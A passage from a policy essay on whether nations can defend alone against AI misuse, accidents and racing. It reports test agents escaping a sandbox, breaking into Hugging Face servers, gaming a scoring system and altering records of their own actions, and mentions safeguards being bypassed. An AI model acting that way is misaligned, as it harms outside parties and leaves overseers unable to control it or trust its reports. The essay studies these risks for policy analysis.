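The condition shows whether cooperation is a good deal, but premise 2 is about whether a country is safe enough without it. A country can gain far more than it spends by acting alone and still leave the problem almost unsolved. For example, Barrett reproduces a 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency of what would happen if the United States carried out the Montreal Protocol by itself. The benefits to the United States would have been 65 times the cost, but the ozone layer would still have been 49% depleted by 2100, compared with 50% if nobody did anything and 1.2% if all parties complied.

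Whether a defence is insufficient therefore depends on how much risk a government will accept. Suppose a government will accept an expected loss of $0.1 billion a year. If its defences stop 99% of the harm, its expected loss is $0.096 billion and it does not need help, although a cheap agreement might still save it money. If they stop 90%, its expected loss is $0.96 billion, falling to $0.25 billion after all five countries improve, so cooperation is worthwhile but insufficient. If the government with 90% effective defences would accept a loss of $0.3 billion, cooperation would reduce its loss to an acceptable level. Premise 2 is true in this last case, but false for the government with 99% effective defences.

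Over ten years, a 9.6% annual chance of a release adds up to a 64% chance of at least one, and a 2.5% annual chance adds up to 22%. A minister who expects to leave office soon may still find a 9.6% annual chance tolerable.

Economics cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. A country that earns a lot from its AI companies may reasonably accept more risk than one that earns nothing from them, yet both are exposed to the same release. Anyone who says that national defences are insufficient should at least say how much risk they would accept, over what period and for whom.

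### Who pays and who decides

In a best-shot problem, countries still have reasons to talk to each other, even though one country's effort can be enough and premise 2 may therefore appear to fail. The first is cost. Barrett expects that a country will probably act alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If only the combined benefits of several countries exceed the cost, those countries will have to share it, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN. Anomaly warns that even when one country would gain by paying for everything, its leaders would rather another capable country paid, so each may wait for the other while the asteroid gets closer.

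Whoever pays usually expects more say. The permanent members of the UN Security Council pay a larger share of the peacekeeping budget than of the ordinary UN budget, and each can veto a peacekeeping mission. In Barrett's view, spreading the costs more widely increases the pressure to change the Council's voting rules or membership.

Asteroid defence raises harder questions about who decides. A failed deflection could move the impact from one country to another, and the lawyer Evan Seamone considers whether a government would be liable for this, or for doing nothing. Some plans involve nuclear explosives. The Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* argues that using them would be controversial even to save humanity, since it would severely test the legal limits on nuclear weapons. *Planetary Defense and International Law* (2018) describes two new intergovernmental bodies at the UN,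 one to detect asteroids and one to plan the response. It calls them embryonic, but governments evidently did not think they could leave asteroid defence entirely to the most capable country.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the rocket may be a safety method that works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competitors should share certain research, such as ways to evaluate risks, because a serious incident anywhere could turn people against the technology everywhere. But a company may want to keep a method secret if the method also improves its products. Other defences could also be used to cause harm. A country that could shut down dangerous AI systems anywhere in the world might protect everyone, but it could also shut down its rivals' hospitals and power stations, so those rivals would want some control over when it used that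 power.

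## Misuse: how far one country's defences reach

For deliberate harm, premise 2 depends on how well a country's actual defences work, because an international agreement adds little if they already stop nearly all attacks. A government can try to prevent the model from helping an attacker, or protect the target so that the attack fails.

### Defences at the source

Commercial models have several source-side defences against misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs called filters check what users type and what the model answers, and block whatever looks harmful. Customer checks limit risky functions to people who have shown who they are and why they need those functions. Under staged access, a developer gives a new model to a small group before everyone else. Security for the model's weights, or trained parameters, keeps thieves from copying the model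 and running it without the other defences.

Refusals and filters have improved, but experts still get past them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Between two models released six months apart, the time its staff needed to get help with biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours, which is enough expert work to deter most amateurs but not a hostile state.

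Safeguards also differ between models, and an attacker can pick the weakest. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 safer than its own models but found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated abuse. Those models are long out of date, but attackers can still choose among newer ones.

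Developers now use staged access for some of their most capable models. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Staged access gives others time to prepare, but the company decides how much time they get and whom to trust.

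AI model weights are hard to protect against a determined government. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might also take a model's discoveries, such as a new way to break codes.

Even imperfect safeguards have some value, because they leave a record of misuse. In 2025, an attacker who automated most of an intrusion got past a commercial developer's safeguards, but the developer could see what was happening and close the accounts.

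### What source-side defences cannot reach

The United States can order OpenAI to filter dangerous requests, but it cannot order DeepSeek in China to do the same.

Governments also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. An open-weight model can run on the user's own machine, where the developer can neither filter requests nor close an account. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions on ordinary computers. He also cites the AI Security Institute's finding that users can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, because techniques to prevent tampering do not yet work well enough. A stolen model would be just as hard to control, and its developer might not know about the theft.

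Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. Both estimates are a year old, and the gap in the particular skill an attacker needs may differ from the average. The estimates also leave out models that companies have not released, so they may understate closed models' lead.

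The leaders stay ahead because they benefit from falling costs too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More people can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect), and anyone who spends as much as before gets a better model (the performance effect).

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. But a company that spends $100 million two years from now would get a model that would cost $1 billion to train today.

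Many attackers will not need to train a model, because they can download one and pay only to run it. The cost of running a model has fallen even faster than the cost of training one. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the companies that spend the most will usually reach dangerous capabilities first. They want those companies to test for such capabilities and share what they learn, while governments prepare for the capabilities to become widely available.

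Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period of preparation an adaptation buffer. It runs from when a capability first appears at the frontier until it becomes widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use the buffer to make society more resilient, because stopping a capability from ever spreading is unrealistic and would require very intrusive controls.

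If open-weight models catch up with the frontier in six months, there is time to put in place a defence that takes three months, but not one that takes ten years. A country can speed up defensive work at home, but it can lengthen this buffer only if it controls every developer near the frontier, because the buffer may end as soon as the least careful developer releases its weights.

### Software: finding flaws and installing repairs

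AI could change who wins a conflict even if it helps attackers and defenders equally. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more. In its model of cyberattacks, extra investment favours the attacker when investment on both sides is low and the defender when it is high.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance x of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with 100 × x × (1 − x) flaws to use.

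| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker finds that the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.99 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's repairs remove few of the flaws the attacker finds. The overlap grows as both find more, and a defender who finds nearly all the flaws will have repaired almost everything the attacker discovers. AI that searches thoroughly should therefore help defenders eventually, but it could make things much worse first. The surge in AI-assisted repairs to Firefox suggests that its makers may be moving towards the bottom of the table, although nobody knows how many flaws are left.

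Early access is meant to put defenders ahead during the dangerous middle period. If the defender in the example finds 90% of the flaws while the attacker still finds 10%, the attacker has one usable flaw left instead of nine.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a broad release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to major partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic and OpenAI Signal an AIWS Need for Trust Infrastructure in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this and a similar pilot at OpenAI. Countries outside these programmes benefit too. A repair to Linux, for example, is available to a hospital in Barbados as soon as the maintainers publish it.

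The hospital still has to install the repair, and the table assumes that it does so at once. If both sides find 99% of the 100 flaws, an attacker can use all 99 against a computer that nobody has updated. Publishing a repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is.

The WannaCry worm of May 2017 disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used. Organisations are still slow to fix known flaws. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they had fully fixed only about 54% of those in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and had taken a median of 32 days to do so.

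Thirty-two days is well within a buffer of several months, so it looks like a competent government could solve slow patching on its own. It could require hospitals and power companies to update quickly and pay for staff to do it. Low-income countries would need outside help to do the same.

In June 2026 intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems may be months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, said the same in an open letter about threats to hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The letter also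 described a "defenders' window" in which AI could repair weaknesses that had accumulated for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). These companies have an interest in the warning because they sell the models that attackers and defenders would use, but the intelligence agencies, which do not sell models, gave a similar estimate.

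Some attacks will succeed, and a country can prepare for those too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. It divides the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a Barbadian bank, the threat of prosecution might help to avoid an attack, patched software defends against it, and backups and insurance remedy the damage. The bank and its government can arrange the patches, backups and insurance themselves, and need foreign help mainly with prosecution, if the criminal lives abroad.

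### Biology: defences that take longer

A defender who learns about a dangerous pathogen has to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, because the human immune system can't be sent an update the way software can. More research helps, but defences against pathogens may not reach the favourable end of the table for a long time.

Defences can also work earlier, when someone tries to obtain the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the customer used, including open-weight models. A country can require every supplier on its territory to screen orders, but a group abroad can buy from a foreign supplier. The companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which screen voluntarily, estimate that they have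 about 80% of the world's capacity, and the remaining suppliers may be less careful.

Screening also has to keep up with AI. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that some screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The researchers warned suppliers privately and helped develop an update before publishing. The improved software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Although one research group could find the weakness for everyone, each supplier had to install the update.

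If an outbreak starts anyway, early detection gives a country more time to respond. A country can test its wastewater and arriving air passengers for unfamiliar pathogens, but it will learn of an outbreak sooner if the country where it began is also testing and tells others promptly. Masks and better ventilation help even before anyone has identified the pathogen, and a government can stockpile masks and improve ventilation without foreign cooperation.

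Vaccines take the longest. In the Covid-19 pandemic, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine partnership, wants to cut this to 100 days. A fast-spreading virus could still travel during those 100 days, and factories would then have to make billions of doses. The United States could develop a vaccine by itself, but Barbados would almost certainly have to import one, and might have to wait while the producing countries supplied their own people.

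A six-month buffer is little use against this timetable, because nobody can make a vaccine for a pathogen that does not yet exist. But governments can use the time to tighten screening, build factories and install better ventilation. The evidence does not yet show how much AI adds to the danger, but these measures would be worth having even if it adds little.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

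Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. Online banking, messaging apps and software updates rely on it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are thought to take far too long to solve. If someone finds a much faster solution, every system that uses the method becomes weaker, even if it was programmed well.

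On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

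The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as protecting them, had made a similar assessment with two other agencies on 2 December. The three agencies added that cybercriminals and adversaries would inevitably use such AI widely. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

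No official has named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the views of security experts. Several suspect elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the two main methods that secure today's web, though some of them may be guessing. The weaknesses are separate from a quantum attack Anthropic published on 30 November, which targets the newer algorithms. At the sizes in current use, that attack takes more computation than older attacks, according to Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys*.

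Finding the weaknesses was close to a best-shot problem, because one capable laboratory was enough to warn everyone. But two companies found them independently, so others may too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Even if the United States kept the methods secret, it could still face a foreign attacker who had worked them out.

Protection depends on every organisation replacing the old algorithms it uses. Much of this work had begun before December because of the threat from quantum computers. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, says that 73% of human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that about 70% of UK internet traffic does, as Martin reported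 in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

These percentages overstate how safe the internet is. Goldberg and Voci explain in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that the move to post-quantum encryption is well under way, but the move to post-quantum authentication has barely begun. Encryption keeps a message secret, while authentication shows who sent it. If an attacker can forge proof of identity, a customer may open an encrypted connection to a fake bank, or a power station may install a fake software update.

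Both ends of an encrypted connection must also support the new algorithms. If a Barbadian bank installs them but a bank it deals with in another country does not, the two must keep using the old ones or stop communicating. Upgrading does not protect data that someone has already copied, such as a Barbadian health record that a foreign spy intercepted last year. CBS News reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

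Governments had set quite different timetables before the December announcements, which techUK's *UK post-quantum cryptography* compares:

| Country or bloc | Target dates | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Initial plans by 2028, highest-priority systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 | Advisory |
| European Union | National plans under way by the end of 2026, high-risk uses in critical infrastructure by 2030, medium-risk uses by 2035 | Coordinated, but national arrangements differ |
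| United States | Encryption by the end of 2030, authentication by the end of 2031 | Binding for the most sensitive federal systems |
| Australia | Everything by the end of 2030 | Recommended |
| Japan | Government agencies by 2035 | A target in principle |

Some of these dates will probably change. Soghoian reports that the US standards agency, NIST, plans to retire the vulnerable algorithms sooner, and Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems off them by mid-2027. Britain has kept its dates but says organisations should not treat them as optional.

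Even the most ambitious government target for replacing vulnerable cryptography is years away, whereas open-weight models may catch up within months. A NIST cryptographer cited by The Korea Times says past changes of this kind took 10 to 15 years. A US federal watchdog found that none of 24 government agencies had fully completed three basic steps: listing their vulnerable cryptography in order of priority, estimating the cost of replacing it, and testing the replacements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* notes that the watchdog first sent its report to the agencies in September 2025, so some may have made progress since.

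Money should not be the main obstacle for large organisations. A consultant at Boston Consulting Group estimates that migration would cost a total of 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. Old equipment is harder to deal with. Engineers may be able to update the software in an electricity substation but not the part that checks whether an update is genuine, so they may have to replace the hardware. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down.

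Governments have had little to do with the switch to post-quantum encryption so far. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of one million web domains, found that nearly half used it by default in March 2026, mostly because the companies that run their infrastructure had switched it on. Most domains that governments or other owners run themselves still used the old methods, and adoption bore little relation to national policies. A small business in Barbados may already be better protected than some ministries because its web host made the change.

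Nearly all of these domains use the same combination of an older elliptic-curve method and a newer post-quantum one. An attacker has to break both to read the traffic, so it stays secret even if one method turns out to be weak. But if AI eventually broke both, traffic to nearly all of these domains would be exposed at once.

The warning did not reach every country equally. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, whereas countries without such channels may have had only the public statements, from which they could not judge how urgent the problem was. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it had, but other governments cannot check, and they depend on an agency with a reason to keep such weaknesses secret.

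### The case for national resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that governments should rely on resilience rather than on controlling who has powerful models. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model does not have. For example, a manager and a fraudster can make the same request for a persuasive email to a company's staff. Email filters, browsers and operating systems are better placed to stop the fraud, and they also work against criminals who do not use AI. The paper also argues that restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone.

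Restrictions on open-weight models can also weaken defenders. A hospital that Anthropic or OpenAI has not invited into its early-access programme may have to use an open-weight model to look for security flaws, and so may a researcher who cannot send confidential code to a foreign company. Gomes makes a similar argument for poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips that advanced AI needs, so open-weight models are one of the few ways other countries can run AI under their own control.

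He adds that people who lose legal access may turn to smugglers or unsupervised providers. The US Department of Justice, for example, broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips. Keeping a model closed does not fully protect its safeguards either, because some developers let customers retrain their closed models, which can weaken the safeguards.

The December weaknesses offer some support for this view. Standards written in one country and software from a few companies have already protected most web traffic without a treaty or inspectors. In July 2026, before the announcement, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a shortened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green,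 who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and could test the new ones before relying on them.

This is a strong argument against making control of models the main defence, but it does not show that each country can defend itself. The filters, browsers and standards that protect Barbados mostly come from abroad. This dependence may be harmless, since Barbados can buy or download them without joining an organisation. It becomes dangerous when the supplier has a reason to withhold something, such as details of a weakness its spies can use or vaccines its own citizens need. Gomes himself wants international arrangements similar to the IAEA's, with safeguards built into chips, to make open-weight models safer.

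Resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. But attackers can use a new capability as soon as they can run it, without waiting for hospitals and ministries to reorganise their work.

### Which threats one country can handle

For scams and ordinary computer break-ins, premise 2 is mostly false. A well-run country can keep its losses tolerable with filters, prompt software updates and backups, even if every criminal has an open-weight model. Poorer countries often cannot, but they need aid more than they need a new AI organisation.

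Worms and attacks on infrastructure are harder to judge. Fixes usually exist or soon will, and a government can make its own hospitals and power companies install them. Over the next few years, however, AI may find flaws faster than organisations can install fixes, and the countries that maintain the most important software will hear about flaws before others. During that period, Premise 2 is probably true for countries outside the early-access programmes. A system for sharing warnings fairly would help them more than a limit on models.

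Premise 2 is also true of the cryptographic weaknesses, at least until the migration to post-quantum standards is complete. No country can upgrade the other end of its foreign connections or take back data that spies have already copied. But the standards already exist, so governments mainly need each other to move quickly, give early warning and set compatible timetables.

Premise 1 seldom holds for a toxin such as ricin, because the affected country's own police and hospitals can do most of what is needed. That country still benefits if foreign DNA suppliers screen their orders.

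Contagious engineered pathogens are the strongest case for premise 2. No country can make foreign laboratories and DNA suppliers take care, and a virus may spread widely before anyone has a vaccine. An island can delay the virus's arrival by closing its borders, and New Zealand kept Covid-19 largely under control this way until it had vaccinated most of its people. But Barbados, which depends heavily on tourism, could not afford to stay closed for nearly as long. It would also still need someone abroad to make the vaccine.

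## Accidents: protection from another country's mistakes

A foreign AI developer's mistake could also harm Barbados. Some defences against misuse would not help, because there may be no criminal to deter or suspicious customer to turn away. An accident can even happen inside the developer's laboratory before anyone outside has used the model, as one did in the United States in the summer of 2026.

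### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It gave AI agents a set of exercises called ExploitGym in a test environment that should have kept them off the open internet. For the test, it switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Without being told to, the agents left the test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

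OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents were looking for the answers to the exercises. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, corrected this in August. The agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and they spent most of their effort getting the automatic scoring system to accept those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, and they altered records of their own actions, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

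OpenAI had chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and reported it to law enforcement before learning who was responsible, as Gold reports in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were behind the attack.

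The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the known damage was limited. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, which made the incident easier to deal with. Alabama's attorney general, for example, has sent OpenAI a subpoena. But the agents could have attacked a foreign company in much the same way. If they had broken into a Barbadian bank, Barbados would have had to ask the American authorities for help.

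### The UN Panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September 2026. According to the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Three conditions could lead to it: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said that all three occurred together that summer. By the Panel's definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days, although people stopped them in the end.

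Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's list of safeguards that failed at once: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The Panel sees this as a reason to combine several layers of protection. But layers add less safety than they seem to if the same company can neglect all of them. Four safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but at OpenAI they probably were not.

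Ordinary software faults often become rarer as a product improves, but the Panel warns that misalignment may not, because a more capable agent can be better at finding loopholes and hiding what it does.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it makes no recommendations. It says that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It also says that failures can cross borders and that no country sees enough incidents on its own to identify every emerging pattern. That is a good reason to share incident reports, a much smaller step than agreeing on common rules.

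### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Some experts draw a simpler lesson. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its test environment badly and exposed another company to harm. In her view, OpenAI's story of models capable enough to escape also serves as advertising and steers lawmakers towards kill switches, when they should require audits and incident reports. A security expert told The Stack that proper monitoring would have raised an alarm as soon as the agents got out. Newport does not think any agent went rogue, because ExploitGym's tasks require these systems to hack.

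The August reports support part of this. OpenAI did miss warnings, and the Panel agrees that the immediate lesson is about basic cybersecurity. But Klonick wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. Stronger security would have contained the agents without removing their tendency to cheat. Newport's point is also incomplete, since being given a hacking exercise doesn't permit an agent to hack a real company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, made this distinction in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether ordinary security will contain future agents that can understand it and plan around it.

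Barbados has a problem whichever side is right. If ordinary security would have been enough, prevention was cheap, but only OpenAI or the American government could have insisted on it. Oddly, a rich company with so much to lose did not take these precautions voluntarily. Speed may be part of the explanation, as OpenAI said the strict controls it introduced afterwards came "at the cost of research velocity".

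### How a race reduces safety

Developers in a race can face the same prisoner's dilemma as the five countries in the earlier example, because a careful developer may fall behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this happens.

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise works as planned.

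Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.9, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. But the races it would have won anyway are now slightly more dangerous, which loses it 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The team still gains about 0.004 overall, and its rival has the same incentive to lower its safety.

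Both teams have a reason to keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. In general, n teams that know nothing about capabilities stop at a safety level of µ/(e × n), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The chance of a disaster is now 50%. If both teams had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, but its expected payoff would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25.

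The model's formulas give these chances of disaster in other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The inputs are invented, so only the comparisons matter. Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples more teams make it more dangerous. Raising µ to 2 also makes the race safer, because teams differ more in skill and cutting corners is less likely to decide the winner.

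More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is only 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. However, their model makes the strong assumptions that the team with the best score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

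### What rivals know about each other

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax both assumptions and apply the model to states. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters more, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, so it stays careful.

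States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that learn they are close cut back drastically on safety. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of each state's capability is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, so the United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build more. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had only four. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was public and showed that the two countries were close. The United States then sped up its own delayed satellite project. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to explain the model, so the examples are weak evidence that it is right.

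Their other change, which lets the loser's tests cause a disaster too, fits AI better. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, and the race becomes more dangerous. The agents at OpenAI escaped during a test, long before anyone had won the race. Any company testing similar models could have had the same accident.

Fear of a catastrophe may not stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the danger is the same for every competitor, so it cancels out when each decides whether to wait, however large it is. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful. In their model, two firms choose how fast to go, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states to pause. Much depends on whether slowing down makes a competitor safer,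 which it hardly does if a rival will build the same system a month later.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep slowing down (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026). So although not knowing rivals' capabilities may be safer while everyone is racing, an agreement to slow down will probably require each side to know what the other is doing.

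### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave an example of this pressure in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment that had been in place since 2023. The company had committed to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

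Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards for later models, such as protecting weights against the most capable states. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

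Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that this problem is real, but they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

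Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because the old promise had looked firmer than it was. A footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They point out that it has kept its existing safeguards and will publish regular risk reports.

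Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so nobody knows what it would have done. It also has a commercial interest in arguing that it must keep up. Even so, its decision fits the race model fairly well. Anthropic says that its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse were affordable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy. Competition did not prevent these cheaper precautions, but Anthropic gave up the commitment that could have made it lose its place in the race.

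Companies do sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed the release of its Astra model after the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists then urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development, so they evidently did not think the companies could do it alone.

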